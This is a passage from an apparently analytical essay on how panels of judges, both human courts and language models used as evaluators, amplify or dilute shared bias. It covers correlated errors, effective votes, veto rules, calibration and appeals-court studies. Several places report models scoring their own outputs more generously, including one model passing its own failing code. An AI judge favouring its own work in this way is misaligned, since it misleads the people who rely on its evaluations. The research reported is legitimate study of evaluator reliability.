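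Being right on average is therefore not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later version of the theorem requires each voter to be right more often than wrong whatever the facts are. A judge in a criminal case would have to meet that standard with both guilty and innocent defendants. The judges in the example fail it whenever B deserves to win.

### Close cases and clear ones

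A majority vote can amplify a shared bias or almost eliminate its effect, depending on the strength of the evidence. Kerr and colleagues, who measured bias much as a swap test does, give the example of news coverage that makes every juror 10 percentage points more likely to convict. If the evidence is balanced, the coverage might raise each juror's probability of convicting from 45 to 55 per cent. The chance that a majority of eleven jurors convicts then rises from 37 to 63 per cent. If the evidence is weak and the coverage raises each juror's probability from 5 to 15 per cent, the chance of a majority for conviction stays below 0.3 per cent.

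Kerr and colleagues use this to reinterpret an experiment by Kaplan and Miller with twelve-person mock juries. Before deliberating, jurors thought the defendant guiltier when the defence lawyer behaved obnoxiously than when the prosecutor did. After ten minutes of discussion, the difference had disappeared. Kaplan thought discussion had turned the jurors' attention to the evidence. But the evidence was clearly strong in some trials and clearly weak in others, so the majority's influence could have removed the difference without correcting anyone's reasoning.

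The balanced example is more relevant to a court such as the International Court of Justice, where many easy disputes settle before judgment, and to a benchmark that compares models of nearly equal quality. A panel that seems impartial on easy test cases may therefore be strongly partial on the cases it is meant to decide.

### When judges give scores

Panels that average scores need a slightly different calculation. Let *s* be the number of points by which all the judges overrate A relative to B, and let *b*(*j*) be whatever judge *j* adds to that or takes away. With *n* judges,

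panel bias = *s* + [*b*(1) + *b*(2) + … + *b*(*n*)] / *n*

If two judges overrate A by 3 points and 1 point, and a third underrates it by 1 point, their shared bias is 1 point and their individual biases are 2, 0 and −2. Averaging their scores cancels the individual biases but still leaves A overrated by 1 point.

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) used a model of this kind when they had five language models score one another's answers and their own. The smallest, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave its own answers an average of 8.02 out of 10, while the other four judges gave them 6.91. Averaging all five scores gives 7.13, which dilutes the gap to one fifth of its size. The gap may not be self-preference, because Qwen gave every model between 7.87 and 8.02 and barely distinguished good answers from bad ones.

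Zhu and colleagues propose having the judges take turns, so that each scores an equal share of the answers and the panel makes no more judgments than one judge would. With five scores per question, a single judge picked a different top model from the full panel in 51 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent for judges taking turns. But the standard of comparison was the full panel's average, so a bias shared by all five models would have counted as correct. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cancels only the differences between judges.

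Averaging judges' scores can increase the effect of a shared bias on who wins, even though it doesn't increase the bias itself. Suppose every judge overrates A by one point, and each judge's comparison contains random error with a standard deviation of four points. In an evenly balanced case, a single judge puts A ahead about 60 per cent of the time. With seventeen judges, the random errors largely cancel while the extra point remains, so the average puts A ahead about 85 per cent of the time.

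Averages across many cases can hide errors in individual ones, and a litigant who loses because of a judge's bias is not helped when the same bias favors someone else. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment of 501 sentences on a scale of 1 to 7, using a variety of prompts and scales. The typical set-up's ratings of individual sentences were off by 0.37 points on average, but errors in opposite directions offset each other, so its average rating was within 0.07 points of the human average.

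### How many votes a panel is worth

The examples so far assumed that judges vote independently, which a secret ballot does not guarantee. Judges who never speak to one another may still have seen the same misleading document or learned the same method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such common causes usually make votes agree more often than they would by chance. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that several sources with related errors provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the *effective number of votes*.

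It can be derived in a few steps. Suppose each of *n* judges makes errors with variance *v*, and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The covariance of each pair is then *rv*. The variance of the sum of all the errors is the *n* variances plus *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, or *nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

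*v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average error of *m* independent judges has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

effective number of votes = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

For nine judges with a correlation of about 0.44, the denominator is about 4.5, so the panel is equivalent to about two independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found nearly this much correlation in a real panel of language models. Adding judges with the same correlation soon stops helping, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is about 2.3. More rarely, errors tend to offset each other, in which case *r* is negative and the panel is equivalent to more independent votes than it has members.

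The effective number of judges describes the variance of an average, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that it does not predict how often a majority will be right. In an extreme case, five of nine judges are copies that always make the same errors, and the other four are independent of them and of each other. The average correlation across all 36 pairs is 0.28, which gives an effective number of 2.8. But the five copies always outvote the other four, so the panel decides every case as a single copy would. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a group like this, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions get worse.

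### Correlated errors and a shared lean

Correlated errors and a shared lean are easy to confuse because both make judges agree. The table shows them separately for nine judges in the close case between A and B.

| Nine judges | Effective number of votes | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| No lean, independent votes | 9 | 50% |
| No lean, correlation of 0.44 | 2 | 50% |
| Each votes for A 60% of the time, independent votes | 9 | 73% |
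| Each votes for A 60% of the time, correlation of 0.44 | 2 | 62% |

Judges with correlated errors but no lean make mistakes together, but those mistakes help B as often as A, so their panel is impartial, though larger than it needs to be. Judges who share a lean but vote independently produce the most partial verdicts in the table, even though they have the highest possible score for independence. The score doesn't reflect their lean because calculating a correlation involves subtracting each judge's average error, which removes any constant lean.

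The 62 per cent figure comes from a *beta-binomial* model, in which the probability that a judge votes for A varies from case to case, but the judges vote independently within each case. Yang and colleagues used such a model to predict the accuracy of panels made of repeated samples from one language model. On a set of deliberately misleading questions, the beta-binomial predictions were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for a prediction that treated all the votes as independent.

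In the last two rows, A's chance of winning rises from 62 to 73 per cent when the operator replaces similar models with more independent ones that share the old lean. Independence makes a panel more accurate when its members are competent and impartial, but it also strengthens the effect of a shared lean.

If judges share a lean that appears only when a particular party is involved, they err together in that party's cases, which raises the correlation between their errors across all cases. Kohli's nine models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent voting would have produced fewer than one such failure. Wrong answers of "contradiction" made up 51 per cent of these shared errors, although "contradiction" was the right answer to only 16.5 per cent of the questions. A strong correlation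 between judges' errors is therefore a reason to look for a shared lean, though they may share one even when the correlation is weak.

### What agreement is worth

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right in 99.99 per cent of such cases.

Unanimity can even count against a verdict. The University of Adelaide's *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016) describes an ancient Jewish law under which judges could not convict a suspect of a capital crime if all of them voted guilty. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses mathematically how unanimous evidence can reduce confidence. In an invented example, A and B are equally likely to deserve to win, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a hidden fault makes every judge vote for A. Otherwise each judge votes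 independently and is right 70 per cent of the time. If three judges all vote for A, the probability that A deserved to win is 83 per cent. With nine unanimous judges it falls to 64 per cent, and with seventeen to 51 per cent. Without the fault, seventeen such judges would almost never all agree, so their unanimity is much stronger evidence of the fault than of A's case.

*Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, objects to a similar claim about witnesses at a police line-up and suggests that it depends heavily on an assumption of independence. The example does assume independence. If honest judges often agree because they have seen the same evidence, unanimity is less suspicious, but it also gives the verdict weaker support, because their votes are equivalent to a smaller number of independent votes.

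Agreement among judges is stronger evidence when it goes against their known biases. Suppose A's own judge votes for A 95 per cent of the time when A deserves to win and 85 per cent when it does not, while B's judge votes for A 15 per cent of the time when A deserves to win and 5 per cent when it does not. A vote for A raises the odds that A deserved to win by only 12 per cent if it comes from A's judge, but triples them if it comes from B's judge. Posner and de Figueiredo suggest that states may reason this way and be more inclined to comply with a judgment when their own judge has voted against them.

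## What tests of diverse model panels have found

In early 2024, developers who used a model to grade other models' answers mostly chose GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a panel of three smaller models from different families instead: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The three models judged separately. A majority vote decided whether an answer was correct, and chat replies received the average of the three scores.

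The table shows how well each judge agreed with human annotators on three sets of factual questions, measured by *Cohen's kappa*. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
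| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel scored higher than GPT-4 on all three datasets, and GPT-4 cost seven to eight times as much to run. The panel's lead over its members was much smaller, and one member, Haiku, scored higher than the panel on HotpotQA. GPT-4's lower scores were partly due to its prompt. On Natural Questions, an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, about level with GPT-3.5.

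Verga and colleagues also found the panel more even-handed. They compared the accuracy score each judge gave a model with the score human annotators gave it. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest of any judge. On one set of questions, models that also served as judges rated themselves more generously than the other judges did. *Language Model Council* (2024) extended the idea to 20 models that judged one another, and also reported less self-preference. Both results would be expected if a panel dilutes the bias of each judge.

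### Nine judges and the best of them

By May 2026 much stronger models were available, and Kohli tested whether a panel of them could beat its own best member. The nine judges came from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Two of the test collections, MNLI and SNLI, use the sentence-pair task described earlier. In a third, AlphaNLI, the judge chooses which of two explanations better fits a pair of events. Kohli took 1,000 questions from each collection. A hundred people had labelled each question, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli also used RewardBench, a collection of paired answers with a fixed correct choice.

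| Collection | Effective number of votes | Panel's accuracy | Best member's accuracy | Predicted accuracy with independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best member beat the panel on three collections, and the panel's lead on MNLI is small enough to be due to chance. Beating the best member is a hard standard, because an operator would have to know which member that is, and it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. The average member scored 67.5 per cent on MNLI, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would on average. For someone with no labelled examples, a panel is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the risk of picking a bad judge.

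On MNLI, the errors of judges from different developers were almost as correlated as those of judges from the same developer. The correlation was 0.44 for the two OpenAI models and also for the two Meta models, while pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs each combined two families: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). Kohli also tried a panel with only the best judge from each family. It was worth 1.93 votes, less than the 2.09 of an average panel of seven, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions.

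Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent. Asking for reasons had also made Chupilkin's models more alike.

### How much of the correlation comes from ambiguous questions

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. If 55 out of 100 people choose one label and 45 choose another, every model that agrees with the 45 is marked wrong. Of the 51 MNLI questions that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the most ambiguous third of the collection. For 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the "correct" label.

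Kohli's data from human annotators give a rough estimate of how much ambiguous questions contribute to the correlation between models' votes. To simulate a vote by ten people, he drew ten of the annotators' labels at random for each question. The ten were worth 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Random draws for the same question cannot influence each other, so the whole shortfall from ten must come from some questions being more ambiguous than others. Under the formula for effective votes, these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the models. Ambiguity could therefore explain about a fifth of the models' correlation on MNLI and half of it on AlphaNLI.

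The judges' errors are correlated even when the questions are clear. On the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar ambiguity, which preserved the effect of broad differences in difficulty but removed any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, which suggests that broad differences in difficulty explain only a small part of it.

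*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) avoided relying on a single correct label by comparing the spread of 32 models' answers with the spread of 100 people's answers on the same three collections. It then calculated how many randomly chosen human labels would match the human spread as well as the models did. The results were 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 labels. When answers were scored as right or wrong, the same 32 judges were worth about two votes, as Kohli's nine had been. Taking human disagreement into account therefore makes the panel look somewhat better, but it still falls far short of 32 judges. On a separate collection of online comments, a different set of 32 models was worth about one and a half human labels at recognising toxic comments.

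Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate judges did not make the best panel. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with models ranked between 15th and 32nd for accuracy. In all eight comparisons, some replacement made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The strong models they removed had mostly duplicated one another. However, finding the right replacements required human labels.

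### Copies of one model

A panel made from one model is worth even less. In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times on deliberately misleading pairs of answers. The errors in repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. At those levels, five votes from a Qwen3 model are worth about 1.03 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model about 1.3.

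The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote and 48.2 per cent with five. If the five votes had been independent, its accuracy would have fallen to about 43 per cent, because a judge that is wrong more often than right does worse as independent votes are added.

Panels that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been if their judges' votes had been independent, which agrees with Kohli's result. The judges on those panels all had the same prompt, so the test doesn't show whether different instructions would have made their errors more varied.

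### Less bias in the scores, few better verdicts

The most encouraging result for panels came in October 2026, when Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined their ten models in groups of three to rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Groups of three different models, whose prompts and rating scales could also differ, had a mean bias 37.0 per cent lower than a single judge on sentiment and 34.6 per cent lower on toxicity. When only the model differed, the reductions were 27.9 and 18.6 per cent. Most of the benefit came from adding a second judge, and judges beyond the third added little.

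*Bias* here means a judge's average error over all the sentences, so errors in opposite directions offset each other. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average size of a single judge's bias was only 0.07 points on sentiment and 0.16 on toxicity, so the groups removed about 0.03 and 0.06 points. Grouping reduced bias because each model tended fairly steadily to rate too high or too low, and these tendencies partly cancelled across models.

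When the judges rated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, their ratings were too high by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to the 7-point scale. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was also 0.31, so nearly all of these judges must have erred upwards. A panel of three different models using this scale would therefore have kept most of the error. The bias came from the form of the question, which an operator normally sets once for the whole panel.

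This reduction in bias is compatible with Kohli's finding that panels add little accuracy, because a judge's general generosity is separate from its mistakes about particular answers. Suppose answer Y deserves 6 points and answer Z deserves 5 because of an error that all three judges miss, so each rates Z two points too high. One judge is also a point too generous with both answers, and another is a point too strict. Averaging the three judges' scores cancels the generosity and strictness, but Y gets 6 and Z gets 7, so the panel still prefers the worse answer.

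| Judge | Score for Y | Score for Z |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 7 | 8 |
| Neither | 6 | 7 |
| Strict | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 7 |

Averaging cancels out the judges' generosity and strictness, so Y gets exactly the score it deserves. But Z still wins, as it did with each judge individually. A judge's overall generosity never affected the choice between the two answers, because it raised both scores equally. The panel could have corrected the verdict only if most of its members had noticed the error.

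A party to a dispute cares about the verdict in their own case, and a panel's average bias is a poor guide to that. Evidence that the panel cancels out its members' leanings towards one side within a case would help, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not test whether this happens.

### When nearly every judge accepts the work

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, studied a panel whose members nearly all leaned the same way. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 per cent of it invalid.

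Most of the judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project's own summary, compares this to rubber-stamping. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5 per cent, but also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8 per cent. About a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all fourteen judges.

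Majority voting cannot correct a bias like this. If each of fourteen judges independently caught a quarter of the invalid items, seven or more would object to the same invalid item only about 4 per cent of the time. The panel's actual majority rejected 19.2 per cent of invalid feedback, more than independent judges would have, because the judges tended to notice the same faults.

Jain and colleagues therefore tried a *minority veto*, under which feedback fails if at least four of the fourteen judges reject it. Fourteen independent judges who each caught a quarter of the invalid items would together catch about 48 per cent of them, but the real panel caught 30.9 per cent. With this rule, correlation between the judges lowered the catch rate, since no threshold can catch an item that every judge accepts. The veto also rejected 4.5 per cent of the valid feedback.

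The study mainly aimed to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The worst single judge's estimates were off by as much as 17.6 percentage points. Majority voting reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points, partly because almost a tenth of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. Repairing most of those verdicts reduced it to 4.8 points, and the veto reduced it to 2.8.

These estimates are more accurate than the individual verdicts behind them. The veto still passed about 69 per cent of the invalid feedback, but it also wrongly rejected some valid feedback, and the two kinds of mistake largely offset each other in the total. A roughly accurate total is enough for a developer choosing between models, but it does not help a student who receives bad advice, and it would not help a party to a dispute who loses a case they should legally win.

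In a dispute, a veto would also make it harder for claimants to win. If any four of fourteen judges could block a claim, a claimant would need eleven votes. This might correct a panel that upholds weak claims too readily, but it would bias a panel without that tendency against claimants. On either panel, the judges could still favour one claimant over another. The operator has to know which side the panel favours, and by how much, before choosing the threshold. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose four.

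### Calibration on human labels

Jain and colleagues got their best estimates by using the human labels to measure each judge's lean and then correcting for it. Let *g* be the true share of valid feedback, *t* the probability that a judge accepts valid feedback and *u* the probability that it rejects invalid feedback. Then

share the judge accepts = *g* × *t* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *u*)

Suppose human labels show that a judge accepts 97 per cent of valid feedback and 80 per cent of invalid feedback. If it accepts 95 per cent of a new model's feedback, the share that is valid is *g* = (0.95 − 0.80) / (0.97 − 0.80), or about 88 per cent. The actual method fits the values for all the models and judges together. With human labels for five models, its largest error on the sixth averaged 1.2 percentage points. With labels for one model, its error matched the veto's. With none, its error was 15.8 points,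 because leniency shared by all the judges can't be detected from their votes alone.

The method assumes that *t* and *u* are the same whoever wrote the feedback. Self-preference breaks that assumption. In the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 passed its own failing code far more often than an unrelated model's. Correcting for partiality would require measuring *t* and *u* separately for each party. If a judge accepts 80 per cent of one state's weak claims and 50 per cent of another's, applying the same correction to both leaves the gap as wide as before. The correction also applies only to totals, so it can show that a panel upheld too many claims but not which ones.

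### Weighting the judges

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to tell good judges from bad ones using only their votes. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, built on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assigns each answer a quality *s* and assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference in quality. Their version, BT-σ, divides that difference by a number σ for each judge:

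P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*)) / σ(*k*)])

For two answers one unit apart in quality, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers the better one with probability 0.88, and a judge with σ = 2 with probability 0.62. The method searches for the qualities and σ values that best fit all the judges' preferences, and judges with a low σ have more influence on the final ranking. The method outperformed plain averaging. Judges with a high σ also tended to contradict themselves more, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

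Rewarding consistency makes sense when judges differ mainly in how careless they are, but partial judges can be consistent too. The method also estimates judges' quality from the votes themselves, so a judge gains influence by fitting the panel's overall voting pattern. If eight of nine judges favour one state, the ninth fits badly and loses influence, even though it may be the only impartial one.

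Kohli found that weighting did little for correlated judges. On MNLI, weighting the judges by their known accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent, while a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7. Stable methods closed at most about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent voters on AlphaNLI, their best result, and none of it on RewardBench. Newer weighting schemes have brought only small improvements. *AGORA* (2026) matched or beat a Bradley–Terry model with a weight for each judge, but by at most 0.014 on a correlation scale that runs to 1.

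### Limiting the harm one judge can do

Some judges fail outright, for example by writing replies that the software cannot read and records as zero, or by giving nearly every answer top marks. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) found that the smallest of its thirteen judges wrote unreadable replies to 33 per cent of the multilingual prompts in one benchmark, but the average across judges was 3.4 per cent on that benchmark and 0.6 per cent on another.

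To fix this, they replace the average with the *geometric median*, the point whose total distance from all the judges' scores is smallest. When each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median. If five judges give 7, 7, 8, 7 and 0, the average is 5.8 and the median is 7. The harm stays limited as long as fewer than half of the judges fail.

Acharya and colleagues prove that a single failing judge can shift an average without limit, but this can happen only if the software accepts scores outside the scale. On a scale of 0 to 10, one judge in five can move the average by at most two points. They also injected most of the failures in their experiments themselves. When they corrupted 30 per cent of scores in one such way, three judges with a combined 38 billion parameters did 1.31 times as well as a single judge with 675 billion. When the errors were ordinary random noise, the plain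 average was the better choice.

A median would protect a party against one hostile judge who gives extreme scores, but not against a hostile majority, where it can be slightly worse than an average. If four judges overrate a party by two points and the fifth rates it correctly, the average overrates it by 1.6 points and the median by two.

### What this implies for disputes between states

None of the studies described here tested a multinational panel of models on disputes between states. Abboud and colleagues gave such disputes to models from three countries, but examined each model's answers separately and never had the models vote. The panel experiments used material such as sentence pairs, factual questions and student programs, where nobody's nationality mattered.

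Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that a model from another country is not necessarily an independent voter. In Kohli's test, the errors of Mistral's French model and DeepSeek's Chinese model were more closely correlated than those of the two OpenAI models. That test measured mistakes about sentences, and leans towards states could follow a different pattern, but Bladon and Bent's direct evidence on leans is no more reassuring. Four of the seven post-trained models in their experiment were Chinese, yet after giving reasons six of the seven leaned against China on average, so a vote based on those average leans would have gone six to one against it.

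Such a panel would probably have reduced the influence of Qwen, the one model that leaned towards China. An operator who had been using Qwen alone might have counted it as an improvement that the panel did not favour China. Finding out whether the panel was any fairer would require running the swap test on its majority verdict as well as on each member's vote.

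## What happens when judges discuss the case

In the panel experiments described so far, each model voted separately and a program combined the results. Human judges usually talk before they vote, so one judge can change another's vote. In the earlier example of a close case, one member of a panel of three votes for A 90 per cent of the time and the other two do so 50 per cent of the time. If they discuss the case first, A's chance of winning depends on how those two respond to the partial member.

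| Response of the other two members | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Both ignore the partial member | 70% |
| Each copies the partial member's vote three times in ten | 80% |
| Each votes the opposite way three times in ten | 56% |

Judges could respond to discussion in three ways. A judge may offer an argument or a fact that the others lacked, which helps if they can check it, though a partial judge may offer only what favours one side. A judge who leans towards one side may also restrain that lean for fear that colleagues will notice it, but only if the judge cares what they think and they don't share the lean. Finally, a judge may conform, either because they think so many colleagues are unlikely to be wrong or because they think dissent isn't worth the trouble.

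When a lone dissenter on a panel of three gives in at the end, the verdict doesn't change, because the majority would have won anyway, but the record shows a unanimous bench, hiding the disagreement. Conformity can change who wins if judges speak in turn and the second follows the first. It can also silence a judge who was right and might have persuaded the others. Conformity may be one reason why national judges in Strasbourg are reluctant to dissent alone.

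### Colleagues in American appeals courts

The US federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, are a good place to measure how colleagues affect a judge's votes. These courts decide cases in panels of three and assign judges to panels more or less at random, so panels of every kind hear similar cases on average. If a judge's votes differ from one pair of colleagues to another, the colleagues are probably the reason. If a court instead sent the strongest discrimination claims to panels with liberal judges, those panels would uphold more claims even if no judge influenced another.

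Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, examined 14,874 votes in 4,958 published decisions on contested subjects such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation. They used the appointing president's party as a rough measure of a judge's ideology. The table shows how often judges cast a liberal vote in the areas of law where party made a difference.

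| Judge appointed by | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Republican president | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| A Democratic president | 45% | 51% | 63% |

A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees voted much like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees. The party of a judge's colleagues predicted the judge's vote about as well as the judge's own party did.

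Across all subjects, panels of three Republican appointees reached a liberal result 34 per cent of the time and panels of three Democratic appointees 61 per cent, a gap of 27 points. Individual judges from the two parties differed by only 13 points. Majority voting can widen such a gap even without discussion. If each of three judges independently casts a liberal vote with probability *p*, the probability of a liberal majority is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which never rises more than 1.5 times as fast as *p*. Majority voting alone could therefore widen a 13-point gap to at most 19.5 points. The rest of the gap suggests that like-minded judges pushed one another further, which psychologists call *group polarization*. Some of it may also come from regional differences, since panels of three Democratic appointees may be more common where judges of both parties are more liberal. But the effect of colleagues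 remained strong in a regression that controlled for region and subject.

A single judge from the other party also seemed to restrain the majority. Replacing one of three Democratic appointees with a Republican one lowered the share of liberal results by 11 points, but changing one vote could explain at most 6.5 points of that drop. Replacing one of three Republican appointees with a Democratic one raised the share by 5 points, which the changed vote alone could explain. Sunstein and colleagues suggest a *whistleblower effect*, in which the lone judge points out that the majority is about to depart from existing law, though they call their evidence for it indirect. The votes don't show whether judges were persuaded or just went along, and some may have joined the majority in exchange for a more moderate opinion.

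On criminal appeals, federalism and the taking of private property, neither the appointing party nor a judge's colleagues made much difference to how the judge voted. On abortion and capital punishment, the two parties' appointees voted differently, but their colleagues had no clear effect on them. Discussion may therefore do least to reduce partiality that rests on a firm conviction.

Recent work finds effects of panel composition far beyond these contested subjects. *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen, 2025) used about 640,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020 and found a link between a panel's political make-up and the outcome in types of case that account for about 90 per cent of the total. Democratic appointees tended to side with the litigant who seemed weaker. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2025) found that panels appointed entirely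 by one political party were 3.5 percentage points more likely to reverse a trial judge appointed by the other. Neither paper shows how much discussion contributes, because a panel's composition would also affect the outcome if the judges simply voted.

A judge's leaning can influence colleagues more when that judge is an expert. Miller and Curry found in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals* that judges who sat with a specialist in the relevant area of law were especially likely to vote in line with the specialist's ideology. In Strasbourg, the national judge is the specialist in the respondent state's law, so colleagues have good reason to listen to the member most likely to favour the government.

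### Adding one judge with a different background

Political party is a measure of opinion, so it cannot show whether a colleague with different experience changes votes. In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) compared men who sat with at least one woman to men who sat only with other men. They used data that Sunstein's team had collected on 13 areas of law. Because assignment is not perfectly random and courts in different regions have different judges, they matched each man's vote on a mixed panel with a vote by a similar man in similar circumstances on an all-male panel.

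In cases about sex discrimination at work, male judges were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to support the person alleging discrimination when a woman was on the panel. This effect is at least as large as the difference between women's and men's own votes, which was about 10 points. Boyd and colleagues found no such effect in the other 12 areas of law they studied.

They conclude that women brought information from their own working lives, which men found credible, because a general wish to agree with a female colleague would have affected other areas too. This does not easily explain the absence of an effect in sexual harassment cases, where experience at work would seem just as relevant. Erikson (2022), in *Appellate court assignments as a natural experiment*, reanalysed the discrimination cases by comparing panels only within the same court and period, where assignment is most plausibly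 random. He found an effect of similar size, and women who sided with the plaintiff influenced their male colleagues more than men who sided with the plaintiff did.

Race had a larger effect in Kastellec's *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts* (2013), which covers 182 challenges to affirmative action programmes. Non-black judges voted to uphold the programme 53 per cent of the time when no black judge sat with them and 81 per cent when one did. With controls and matching, the difference was about 25 to 30 percentage points. Of the 30 panels with a black judge, 27 upheld the programme. The samples are small, with only 58 votes from non-black judges who sat with a black colleague.

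Kastellec distinguishes three ways the black judge could have changed those votes: presenting arguments, voting, or merely being in the room. To test whether votes alone could explain the effect, he looked at Republican appointees who were not black. They upheld the programme in about 36 per cent of cases when they sat with two other Republican appointees, and replacing one of those colleagues with a Democratic appointee who was not black made almost no difference. The figure was 67 per cent when they sat with two such Democratic appointees, and 86 per cent when they sat with one black Democratic appointee and one Republican. If the Republicans were simply following a liberal colleague's vote, they should also have responded to a single Democratic appointee who was not black.

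An experiment by Samuel Sommers, which Kastellec describes, shows that a jury's racial makeup can affect its members' views before they discuss the case. Mock jurors watched a simulated trial of a black man charged with sexual assault, and gave a private verdict once they knew who else was on the jury. Those who weren't black were less likely to think him guilty if the jury included two black members. During the discussion, they also raised more facts and made fewer errors than their counterparts on juries without black members. The difference in private verdicts seems to reflect a change in how carefully jurors thought, or in how they wished to appear. The lower number of errors is better evidence that a mixed jury improved their reasoning.

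Nobody has a comparable count of errors for the appeals courts. Kastellec points out that decisions in affirmative action cases can't readily be scored as correct or incorrect. A male judge who learns from a colleague how discrimination works may judge the next claim more accurately, or he may have adopted the colleague's disposition towards plaintiffs, right or wrong. His vote would change in the same way in either case, so a study of colleagues' influence does not show whether partiality spread or shrank.

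Differences in career might bring new information to an international bench too. Dzehtsiarou and Schwartz (2020), in *Electing Team Strasbourg*, argue that states should choose judges for the European Court of Human Rights partly for what they add to the bench as a whole. Some of the court's judges told them in interviews that they valued a mix of professional experience. Yet gender balance was the only criterion for the bench as a whole in the founding documents of 30 international and regional tribunals. Data on every judge elected in Strasbourg since 1998 show a varied bench, which Dzehtsiarou and Schwartz put down to luck, and a trend towards more uniform careers. The interviews are evidence of what judges think of diversity, but not that a former prosecutor, say, votes differently after sitting with a former academic.

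### Correction and collusion in winter sports

Sports judges give numerical marks to competitors whose nationality they know, so researchers can see how a judge treats a compatriot and how the other judges respond. In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014), the economist Eric Zitzewitz reported that judges in ski jumping and figure skating favoured their compatriots, but that the other judges responded in opposite ways in the two sports.

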